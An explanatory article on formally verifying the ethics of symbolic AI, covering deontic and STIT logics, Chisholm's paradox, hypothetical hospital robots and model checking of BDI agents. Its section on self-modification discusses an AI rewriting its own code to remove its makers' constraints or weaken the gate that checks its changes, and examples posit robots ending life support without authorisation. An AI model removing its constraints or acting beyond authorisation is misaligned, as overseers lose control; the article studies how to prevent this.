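# Formally Verifying the Ethics of a Symbolic AI That Can Modify Its Own Code

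## The proposal and the terms it needs

Formal verification of machine ethics is a proposal from the logic-based tradition in artificial intelligence (AI). The plan is to write an ethical code in a formal logic, build a machine that acts by explicit rules, and prove mathematically, before switching it on, that it will obey the code. The ethical code is whatever rules and principles people choose for the machine, stated in words or in logic. The plan is harder to carry out if the machine can rewrite its own program, because a proof about one program may not hold for another.

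### The 2006 thesis

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. Their answer was that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic that people choose. By "robot" they meant any artificial agent, including one that is only software.

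A deontic logic has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", then an action a is forbidden when O(not a) holds and permitted otherwise. In the slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) laid out the procedure. People select an ethical theory, principles and rules, write them in a deontic logic, and program that logic so that a computer can carry out proofs in it. The robot may then act only when a proof shows that the action is permissible, and people must be able to read the proof in ordinary English.

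Such a proof needs premises, and the code alone does not supply enough of them. The 2006 paper has three sets of formulas. Φ_C is the ethical code in logical form. Ω holds general truths, for example that if one moment is later than a second and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. Φ_D describes the particular place where the robot works, down to the floor plan of the hospital. In these terms the robot may do a only if

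Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω ⊢ not O(not a)

where ⊢ means "proves". The authors expected the three sets together to hold no more than about four million formulas. They took no side between ethical theories, and would even let a hospital mix them: a utilitarian rule, which looks to overall consequences, for the dosage of painkillers, and a rule of strict duty for mercy killing.

Whatever the code, the authors wanted proofs of two general conditions:

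1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all relevant actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

The second condition is needed because a robot that never moves could satisfy the first under many codes, but would be useless to a patient who needs medicine. The qualification about ties and conflicts covers cases such as two alarms ringing at once in different rooms, when the robot can answer only one.

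Sometimes the prover will reach no verdict. The robot must then stop and wait while human overseers work out whether the action is permissible, using software that lets them reason about the robot's logic. The proposal's example is a pair of imaginary robots in an intensive care unit. The research programme was still running fifteen years later, when Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, simulated an AI that guards guns. On an ordinary laptop, their automated prover took less than a second to establish that the AI must lock an attacker's weapon, and three seconds to establish that it must not block a shot at the attacker that would save four police officers.

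This scheme uses two kinds of proof. While it runs, the machine has to find a proof that a particular injection is permissible at that moment. Before it runs, its builders have to prove that the program waits for such a proof every time and that it also carries out its duties.

### Why proof and not tests

Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, which suits a logician's methods. Logic has also served computer science well. The third reason, which bears most on safety, is trust. They saw only two ways to establish that software can be trusted. The inductive approach is to run it on test cases and pronounce it trustworthy after enough successes. The deductive approach is to look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Software can pass every trial and still fail the next time it is used, so an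 inductive argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, which is impossible with a valid proof.

Tests can leave almost all of a program's possible inputs unchecked. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, roughly 1.8 × 10^19. Trying a billion of them every second would take about 585 years, whereas a few lines of algebra may settle every case.

Bringsjord put it more bluntly in the slides: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." The paper is milder. Its authors could not see how to do the job without logic, but they did not claim that nobody could. Others give testing a larger role. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a joint paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) grant that testing is less exhaustive than proof. They add that it can cover many more scenarios and is likely to be crucial where physical devices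 and real environments are involved.

### Rules and networks

Symbolic AI is AI that acts by applying explicit rules to statements in a formal language. A symbolic nursing robot might store the statements InPain(Ana) and Prescribed(Ana, morphine), and the rule "if x is in pain and x has a prescription for d, give d to x". It derives Give(Ana, morphine) from these and gives her the drug. A person can read the derivation to see why Ana got morphine, and can work out from the rules what the robot would do for a patient without a prescription.

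A neural network has no such text. Its behaviour comes from many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match examples or earn a reward, and no single weight is the rule about prescriptions. Charisi and colleagues describe learned systems as virtually black boxes because they solve a problem most of the time, but it is unclear whether they are certain to find a solution or why they learned the one they did. This makes it hard to certify that such a system meets any requirement.

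The same authors considered explicit rules far more promising, because people can potentially verify the high-level behaviour of a machine that follows mathematically specified rules before they put it to use. Designers may leave a setting open for a customer to fill in or for the machine to learn, but the setting still has a clear function, so they can check that no value of it breaks a more general principle. All this requires that the designers choose the ethical theory before they build the system, and that the theory stay the same for as long as the system is in use.

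### Specification, program and proof

A specification is the exact formal statement of what a program must or must not do. Suppose a hospital wants a machine to dispense at most four doses of a painkiller a day. If the variable count holds the number of doses since midnight, the specification is that count ≤ 4 at all times. The program sets count to 0 at midnight and otherwise repeats two lines:

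```
if button_pressed and count < 4:
    dispense_dose(); count = count + 1
```

The proof is short. At midnight count is 0, which is below the limit. The program adds 1 only when count is less than 4, so count can never exceed 4. Formal verification means proving mathematically, as here, that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification is what people want. The proof would still be correct if the patient were a small child, for whom four doses may be far too many.

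Engineers have two main ways of getting such proofs. One is model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a finite model. A state of the dispenser consists of the value of count and whether someone is pressing the button. There are ten such states, and count is at most 4 in all of them. If the programmer had typed ≤ instead of <, the model checker would have reached count = 5 and printed the five button presses that lead there. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues called model checking the most popular variety of formal verification. Engineers were using it widely on robots' navigation and internal decisions, but had only just begun to apply it to ethical questions.

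Theorem proving derives the result from axioms by rules of inference, so it can cover infinitely many cases. If each hospital sets its own limit n, a search through states would have to start again for every n. A single proof covers every n, because count starts at 0, which is at most n, and the program adds 1 only when count is below n.

Both methods end in a checker, a procedure that accepts some things and rejects others. A checker is sound if it never accepts what it should reject, and complete if it never rejects what it should accept. A checker that accepts a dispenser program only if the program contains no instruction to dispense is sound, because a machine that gives no doses cannot give five. But it is incomplete, because it rejects the safe program above. Another checker might run each program for one sample day and accept it if the patient got four doses or fewer. This checker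 is complete, because every safe program passes. But it is unsound for the same reason that tests fall short, since a program that goes wrong only on the last day of the month will usually pass.

Logicians also call a logic sound when it proves only true statements. The two uses are related because a checker that accepts programs based on proofs can be no more reliable than the logic those proofs use.

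### Where the hope came from

In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a universal notation for thought. Couturat (2012) explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* that the plan was modelled on algebra, and that its great advantage would be to let people carry out arguments and demonstrations by a calculus, as they do sums. Two philosophers in dispute would pick up their pens and calculate. Bringsjord and colleagues quote Leibniz on this and place their own work in the same spirit. In their version, machine proof takes the role of the abacus, and people reason about what the machine has proved.

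The most famous example of an ethical code for robots is Isaac Asimov's three laws, from his 1942 story "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. The 2006 paper uses the laws as an example and warns that nobody can simply give a robot the English text. Machines of the time could not work directly with natural language. Language models now can, but a proof still needs an exact statement of what is to be proved.

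The paper also argued against Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning published in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) feared technologies that copy themselves, namely genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He recalled science-fiction stories in which robots replicate or mutate until they escape their makers' ethical constraints, and thought that self-replication might prove hard or even impossible to control. He had also spent a career trying to make software reliable and had little confidence in anyone's ability to do so. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Asked how people could ensure that robots behave ethically, Joy would answer "We can't", in Bringsjord's summary of the essay. Bringsjord offered logic as the reply.

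### Programs that change themselves

Joy's mutating robots raise the issue of self-modification, which the two conditions of 2006 do not mention. A program modifies itself when it changes its own rules, its own code, or the part that checks such changes. People who think machine ethics is hopeless often argue that a capable enough AI could edit its source code and remove any constraint its makers had put there. Yudkowsky (2006) took up this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to do so. For example, someone who does not want to commit murder would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable.

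For the remaining problem, honest mistakes, Yudkowsky drew on the way engineers verify computer chips. A manufacturer cannot patch a faulty chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so its engineers prove the design correct. A human engineer chooses each intermediate result to prove, because there are too many possibilities for a machine to search alone. A complex theorem prover generates the formal proof of that result, and a simple verifier checks every step, as reliably over ten billion steps as over ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might one day combine these abilities when it rewrites itself, both inventing and verifying large designs, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes. He offered this as one possible approach and did not develop it.

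Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that strong guarantees may be possible about what an agent is trying to do and how it rewrites itself, because code runs on a chip, which is an almost perfectly deterministic environment. Nobody can guarantee how the agent's dealings with the world will turn out. They set a high standard because an AI might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe. If each change independently carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent. They cited the Gödel machine as an existing toy system. It is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

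A later version of the proposal doesn't require the machine to be symbolic. *Provably safe systems (2023)* proposes that people demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even if the AI is inscrutable. Checking a proof takes little computation, and people can rely on the check without trusting the machine that wrote the proof.

Three more terms are useful for a machine that rewrites itself. The successor is the program that results from a self-modification, and can be thought of as a new agent that the old one builds. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. A designer may also put the gate and the ethical code in a fixed core, a part of the program that self-modification cannot change. Suppose the dispenser can edit its own rules and changes the 4 in its program to a 6. The old proof still holds for the old program, but the successor can now give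 a fifth dose. A sound gate would have rejected the edit. A gate that was also complete would still accept every harmless improvement.

With self-modification included, the proposal has four steps:

1. State the code. People decide what the machine must and must not do, and write it as a specification. For the dispenser one inequality is enough. For "do no harm" it is not.
2. Prove obedience. Someone, or some program, proves that the machine's program meets the specification in every case the specification covers.
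3. Tie the proof to the world. The proof about the dispenser concerns a number in its memory, while the hospital cares about the drug in the patient's blood. Between the two stand the sensors, the moving parts and the world model, which is the machine's formal description of its surroundings and of what its actions will cause.
4. Keep the proof through changes. Whenever the program rewrites itself, the gate has to establish that the successor still meets the specification, and it has to stay sound even if the gate is among the things that the program can rewrite.

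## Writing an ethical code in formal logic

Writing an ethical code formally requires choosing a logic first, because the logic determines what follows from the code. In a poorly chosen logic, sensible rules can imply absurd ones or a contradiction. The usual starting point is standard deontic logic.

### Standard deontic logic

Bringsjord and colleagues set this logic out with one new symbol, two rules of inference and three axiom schemas. OP means that P ought to be the case, where P is any statement. The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then". The two rules are:

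- If P is a theorem, then OP is a theorem.
- From P and P → Q, infer Q.

The axioms are:

- A1: every tautology, such as "P or not P".
- A2: O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be.
- A3: OP → ¬O¬P. If P ought to be, then its opposite is not also obligatory.

The first rule applies only to theorems, so it does not turn facts into duties. A robot that finds a patient on the floor cannot use the rule to infer that she ought to be there.

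Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. OP is true when P holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which everybody does their duty. A3 then means that there is at least one ideal world. This account covers only worlds in which nobody has done wrong, but people in hospitals sometimes do wrong.

### Duties after a duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once someone has broken another obligation. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, if you promise to help a friend on Friday and don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to represent in standard deontic logic. Bringsjord and colleagues retell Chisholm's paradox with a surgeon named Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery"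 and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it".

1. Os. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient so.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He doesn't perform it.

Nothing here looks contradictory, and the authors were willing to bet that it has happened in some hospital. But four more lines follow:

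5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by A2.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by A3.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so once Jones skips the operation, a robot with these premises can prove that any action is permissible, even unplugging a patient. Bringsjord and colleagues listed this as the first of three problems that threatened their method. Even if robots never fail ethically, humans will, and the two general conditions on robots don't cover what to do then.

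Rewriting the sentences in standard deontic logic does not help much. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), to match line 2, the contradiction disappears, but the new line follows from line 1 alone. So does O(¬s → t), because Jones operates in every ideal world, which makes any conditional starting with "if Jones doesn't operate" true in all of them. If line 2 instead becomes s → Ot, to match line 3, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't operate. Both versions make one line redundant, although the English sentence it translates clearly adds information to the story.

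The usual fix is a two-place operator, O(t | s), which means that t ought to be the case given s. According to *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014), this allows all four sentences to be true together. For example, one can rank the possibilities from best to worst: Jones operates and tells the patient, he does neither, he operates without telling the patient, and he tells the patient but doesn't operate. If O(t | s) means that t holds in the best worlds where s holds, then every sentence in the story is true.

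It is still unclear what Jones should do now. If the logic allows him to combine Os with O(t | s) to get Ot, and the fact ¬s with O(¬t | ¬s) to get O¬t, the contradiction returns. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) avoids this by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. In Chisholm's original story, the duty is to go and help the neighbours. Ideally, the person ought to tell them she is coming, but she has decided to stay at home, so she actually ought not to tell them. A robot would need to act on the actual obligations.

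Even the more careful logics have odd consequences. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a series of systems for contrary-to-duty obligations between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derived an anomaly from just three of the axioms, using exam grades from A down to F. He started from two harmless assumptions. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. Then:

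1. Among A and B, "the grade is A" and "the grade is A or C" pick out the same result. So if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A or C. By the same reasoning, if it is C or D, it ought to be A or C.
2. An obligation that holds in two contexts holds in the context that combines them. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
3. An obligation survives when the options shrink, as long as it is still possible to meet it. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
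4. A is no longer among the options, so the grade ought to be C.

A student who cannot get an A therefore has a duty to get a C rather than a B. By the same steps, a robot that had run out of the best painkiller would have a duty to skip the second best and give the third best.

The problem is worse for the strongest version of the 1997 system, which Kjos-Hanssen proved has only three kinds of finite model. The first has no obligations, the second has only obligations to do what is unavoidable, and the third has one forbidden world and only the obligation to avoid it. A hospital therefore cannot use this system to forbid two different outcomes. Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

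Kjos-Hanssen also constructed a model that contains a primary duty and a fallback duty and satisfies five of the axioms, but not the one behind step 2. A designer can therefore have fallback duties without the exam anomaly, but has to give up an inference that seemed harmless. Chisholm's paradox is one of seven puzzle cases in a survey by Parent and van der Torre, and a logic that handles one may fail on another.

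### Agents and actions

Os leaves out who should perform the surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example of why this matters. Jane Doe, a stranger, has a duty not to bring it about that your child is disciplined and a duty not to bring it about that your child is not disciplined, because the matter is none of her business. If p is "your child is disciplined", the nearest formulas in standard deontic logic are O¬p and O¬¬p, which contradict each other, although Jane's two duties do not.

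The logic still needs an operator for agency. If Bp means "Jane brings it about that p", her duties are O¬Bp and O¬B¬p, and she can satisfy both by bringing about neither p nor ¬p. This formalization treats what Jane ought to do as what ought to be the case about her. The philosopher John Horty rejected that equivalence. His *Agency and obligation* (1996) defines what an agent ought to do by comparing the agent's options, using an ordering from decision theory. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and better in some cases.

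Suppose a robot has to move a patient either by hand or with a hoist. Lifting by hand gives the best outcome if a nurse steadies the patient at the same moment, but the patient falls if the nurse does not. The hoist is slower but safe whatever the nurse does. The robot lifts by hand in the best possible world, so lifting by hand is obligatory in a logic that defines duties by what happens in the best worlds. In Horty's ordering, neither option dominates the other, so the robot has no duty to lift by hand and risk a fall.

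Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a simplified version of this logic that covers a single moment. (STIT is short for "seeing to it that".) The worlds in a model are all the situations that could result from the choices that agents are now making. Each agent's options divide the worlds into groups. By choosing, the agent picks a group, and other agents' choices help to settle which world in the group comes about. No agent can block another's options. For each agent at least one option is optimal. Then:

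- does(a, P), "agent a sees to it that P", is true if P holds in every world of the option that a chooses.
- ought(a, P), "agent a ought to see to it that P", is true if P holds in every world of every option that is optimal for a.

In their example, two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other on a British road. Each can keep left or right, which gives four worlds, and they collide in the two where one keeps left and the other right. Traffic law makes keeping left the optimal option for both, so ought(Jade, left) is true. Jade still keeps right in two of the worlds, so the formula that describes her breaking the law is consistent, which will matter for the hospital robots.

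Horty gave the meaning of his operators but a machine needs axioms to calculate with. Murakami supplied them in 2004, proved that they yield all the valid formulas of the logic and no others, and showed that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is valid. The logic includes these principles:

- does(a, P) → P. Whatever an agent sees to is the case.
- ought(a, P → Q) → (ought(a, P) → ought(a, Q)). This is A2 with an agent added.
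- If a has an option that guarantees P, and another agent b has one that guarantees Q, they can choose both options at once.
- If ought(a, P), then a has an option that guarantees P.

The last principle is a version of "ought implies can". It holds because each agent has at least one optimal option, and P is true throughout it, so the agent can guarantee P by choosing that option. Ethicists have read "ought implies can" in several ways, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) explains that the other readings are cumbersome to accommodate in Horty's framework. If the robot that hears alarms in two rooms at once ought to answer the first and ought to answer the second, then it ought to answer both, which implies that it can. It can't, so the two obligations are inconsistent with the facts, and the people who write the code have to decide beforehand which alarm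 comes first.

In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic in a proof system called Athena. Lyon and van Berkel point out that the search for a proof was not guaranteed to end, that the system did not construct explicit proofs by itself, and that it gave no explanation when it failed to find one. Their own algorithm always stops and returns either a proof or a countermodel, a situation in which the formula is false. It may still be slow. They cite a result that deciding formulas about several agents' choices is NEXPTIME-complete, even without obligations, which rules out any algorithm that is fast on all formulas. They grant that methods like theirs may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly.

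### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues tested the approach on a hospital in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain and needs a very costly drug. Each robot could do something terrible:

- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, to get organs for five people who will soon die without them.
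- *delay*: R2 delays H2's painkiller to save the hospital money.

There are four candidate codes. J and J* are harshly utilitarian, while O and O* are closer to common sense. (In these names O is only a label.)

- J: ought(R1, term).
- O: ought(R2, ¬delay).
- J*: everything in J, and ought(R2, delay).
- O*: everything in O, and ought(R1, ¬term).

The paper's English version of J* assigns the duty to delay the drug to R1, but the formula assigns that duty to R2, which has the drug. The error is trivial, but it shows a risk in relying on overseers who read English versions of formulas.

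The authors then rank the outcomes with marks instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that the method needs a utilitarian sum.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

For each code, a theorem prover has to establish whether the code guarantees the best outcome, +!!. J does not, because R1 ends H1's life support under it. Under J*, both robots do harm, which is the worst case. O gets R2 to deliver the painkiller but does not cover R1, so a prover cannot rule out H1's death. Only O* guarantees +!!, because it contains ought(R1, ¬term) directly and ought(R2, ¬delay) through O. If both robots do as they ought, life support stays on, the drug arrives, and the outcome in the table is +!!.

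The "if" carries the whole proof. The authors make what they call a natural and key assumption:

ought(R, ought(R, P)) → does(R, P)

The formula means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it sees to P. They call such doubled obligations "stringent", and compare the formula to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the formula is not a theorem in Lyon and van Berkel's version of Horty's logic. An agent's optimal options are the same from every world in the model, so ought(Jade, left) is true in every world or in none. The doubled obligation is true exactly when the single one is, so the formula is false when Jade ought to ride on the left but rides on the right. The assumption therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do.

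The proof shows that the patients are safe if the robots obey O*. The other three codes offer no such guarantee. R1's program appears nowhere in the premises. If R1 ran a program that unplugged every patient, the derivation would still be valid, but the premise that the robots obey O* would be false. Establishing that premise takes a different kind of work, such as model checking the robot.

The logic also doesn't define +!! as good. If a harsh administrator moved that mark to the cell where both patients suffer, the same query would succeed for J* and fail for O*. The ranking reflects the overseers' judgement, and the proof can only show which code matches that ranking.

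### Principles in place of verdicts

The hospital codes name particular actions and give a verdict on each. Other formalisations state a general principle, and the machine derives the verdicts from it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises a long-studied principle about actions with both good and bad effects, and simulates scenarios with it. The traditional doctrine forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. It would therefore forbid *term*, even though it does not mention life support, because the five people get their organs by means of H1's death.

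A much simpler scheme puts values in a strict order. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want such an order to guide an AI both throughout its training and when it acts. Each property in the code has a priority, a flag for whether it is strict, and a test that returns 1 if an action violates it and 0 if not. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, the program first checks the strict properties. An action that violates one loses to any action that violates none. Otherwise, the program goes down the priorities to the first level where the two actions have different numbers of violations, and prefers the action with fewer.

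In the main example, an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, while lying violates truthfulness. The two actions already differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write the exception "lying is allowed when it protects life", and the program still reports the lie as a violation of truthfulness. Another institution can set different priorities without changing the reasoning program.

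This simplicity makes the tests crude. The published program has a single yes-or-no entry for endangering human life, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand. In the hospital example, if letting five people die for lack of organs counts as endangering life, then *term* and its alternative tie on the top priority, and whether to kill H1 depends on the lower priorities.

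Immanuel Kant's ethics attracts programmers for a different reason. It seems to have a built-in test for consistency. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing the maxim, or personal rule, behind each one. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson worked out one version of this test. Every action comes with the agent's reasons for it. The action passes only if the agent can rationally believe that everyone with those reasons could act the same way while the reasons still hold and the agent acts on them.

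Their example is someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. An ambulance driver's policy of using siren and lights whenever they make a trip faster, emergency or not, also fails if other drivers would then stop paying attention to sirens. The ethical test determines which claim about drivers needs checking, and the authors want the machine to learn from data whether that claim is true.

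Two further principles require an agent to respect other agents' autonomy and to choose an action with the greatest total utility among those that pass the other tests. But Kim and colleagues borrow only the notation of modal logic and define neither a deductive system nor a formal semantics, so a theorem prover cannot yet work with their formulas. The autonomy test also depends on what is possible rather than what is likely. In one case, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that another car is following closely. Braking does not violate the second driver's autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that the cars might not collide, even if they probably will. Braking is surely right here, but it is less clear that a machine should ignore probabilities in general.

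The most ambitious idea is to prove the ethical code itself. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposed using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to do so, and must therefore claim a right to them. The only ground for this claim is being a purposive agent, so consistency requires granting the same right to all other purposive agents. This conclusion, called the principle of generic consistency, is related to the Golden Rule. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a purposive agent, so Kornai hoped that it could no more escape the principle than square the circle, if someone turned Gewirth's reasoning into a formally verified proof.

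David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller later encoded a version of the argument and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Such a check establishes that the conclusion follows from the encoded premises. It does not show that the premises are true, and philosophers have disputed Gewirth's premises since the 1970s. Kornai saw further gaps, since an AGI might not recognise humans as purposive agents, or might tolerate contradicting itself, as people often do.

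### Objections to the code itself

Many people doubt that a formal code could be good enough in any logic. One worry is that a code's rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. Conflict is dangerous in standard deontic logic because a robot can prove any statement from a single conflict, but some other logics and programs limit the effect. Ranking the rules by priority settles many conflicts. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, want provers that can resolve contradictory reports from several machines, or tolerate them and keep reasoning, and that can withdraw conclusions when new information arrives.

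Cases where the code gives no verdict are harder to handle. Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie when two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, so that a person can step in or add a property. The 2006 robots also stop and wait for people when the prover reaches no verdict. Waiting is sensible for R1, since doing nothing keeps H1 alive. But if R2 waits, H2's painkiller comes late, which O* forbids. A code therefore needs to specify what the machine should do while it waits.

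People also disagree about which code to choose. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice to the overseers. Drechsler and Plump argue that a formal code at least exposes disagreement, because anyone can inspect its priorities, but they accept that formalisation cannot settle it. The Kantians Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to settle it by deriving principles from the conditions that make an agent's reasons coherent, so that they need not choose between conflicting intuitions. Kim and colleagues add that the intuitions of professional ethicists are as open to bias as anyone else's. But someone still has to accept the derivation, and utilitarians, for instance, would not accept all three Kantian principles as binding. A hospital that has settled on a code wants the machine to follow it, so a proof of obedience is still worth having, but it does not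 show that the hospital chose well.

The word "harm" is also hard to define. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formal version of Asimov's first law: for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. The formula leaves "injurious" undefined. Surgery injures people to cure them, and reasonable people disagree about whether a painful truth or a lost job counts as an injury. The formula is also far too strong for Horty's logic. Ought implies can in that logic, so the formula entails that every robot can prevent every injury to every human, and a single injury that some robot cannot prevent makes the theory inconsistent.

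The paper proposes avoiding general words where possible. A hospital's code would list specific procedures and classify each as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. This is plausible for a ward with a fixed set of procedures, but much less so for a machine that may do almost anything. The paper acknowledges that the approach is "impotent" if humans cannot formulate a code for some kind of robot, and recommends that nobody put such robots into life-or-death situations. Drechsler and Plump face the same difficulty with manipulation. Their program chooses honest advice over emotional pressure only after something else has labelled the pressure as manipulative, and that label may be wrong.

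Finally, a code can be consistent and precise but still bad. J* is one such code, and a machine could follow it to the letter. Kornai imagines AGIs that consider it morally best to do away with all of humanity except one family and start afresh. But people can work out the consequences of a formal code before they build anything, as with the four hospital queries. Drechsler and Plump's illustrative code shows why they should. It treats non-discrimination as a strict rule, which looks right in their example, where discrimination is weighed against a minor inconvenience. But strict rules come before all priorities, including the protection of life. If one action saves a life by using a discriminatory criterion, and the other discriminates against nobody but endangers that life, the program picks the second. A designer can discover this by entering those two actions, but only if they think of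 the case.

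## Proving that a program follows its code

The hospital proof assumed that both robots obey O*. Verifying that assumption requires examining their programs. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and several colleagues in Britain have been doing this kind of verification since about 2013 for small machines that use an explicit ethical ranking to choose between actions. They use model checking, which is feasible for these machines because of how they make decisions.

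### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most of the machines leave their decisions to a BDI agent, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements that the program has stored about its surroundings, and they can be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. The programmer supplies a list of plans, each with a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs. A nursing robot might have two plans for relieving Ana's pain:

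```
if prescribed and not allergic:  give the drug
if not prescribed:               call a nurse
```

In each decision cycle, the agent reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, drops any goals it has achieved, picks a plan whose guard is true and acts on it. Cameras, motors and route planning stay outside the agent, in ordinary control software that engineers already know how to validate. The agent receives only short statements from that software, such as "Ana has a prescription", so a program can search all the states the agent might be in.

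Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always" and ◇ means "sooner or later". For BDI agents there is also B, "the agent believes". With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", two properties of the nursing robot are:

- □(give → (B prescribed ∧ ¬B allergic)). The robot never gives the drug unless it believes that Ana has a prescription and has no belief that she is allergic.
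- ◇(give ∨ call). Sooner or later, the robot gives the drug or calls a nurse.

They correspond to the two conditions of 2006, that robots do only what is permissible and also do what is obligatory.

The model checker runs the agent. When the agent reads its sensors, the checker supplies one possible set of beliefs and lets the program continue until it finishes or reaches a state that the checker has already examined. The checker then returns to the last reading and supplies a different set. Ana's robot has four possible sets, since each of the two beliefs may be present or absent. The first property holds in all four runs. The second fails when Ana has a prescription and is allergic, because neither guard is true and the robot does nothing. The checker reports this run as a counterexample. If the programmer changes the second guard to "not prescribed or allergic", a new search finds no counterexample,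 which is a proof because the search covers every case.

The search covers every set of beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. Fisher said in a workshop talk that the method verifies "what [the system] tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the system does.

### The least bad plan for an aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this method to an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, had described a prototype in 2013. In normal flight the prototype follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. Its ethical reasoning starts when no such plan applies or when those that apply have failed. The agent then asks a route planner for new plans, and the planner attaches to each one a list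 of the ethical concerns it may violate. (In the prototype, the planner was a set of ready-made answers for each scenario.)

Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means that violating it is worse. To compare two plans, the agent looks first at the gravest concern that each would violate. If these are equally grave, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at the highest rank where the plans differ. When the aircraft runs low on fuel and finds no safe landing site, it has three options:

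| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent chooses the road. The field with people is the worst option because it involves a violation of rank 5. The road and the field with power lines both involve a violation of rank 4, but the field also involves one of rank 3.

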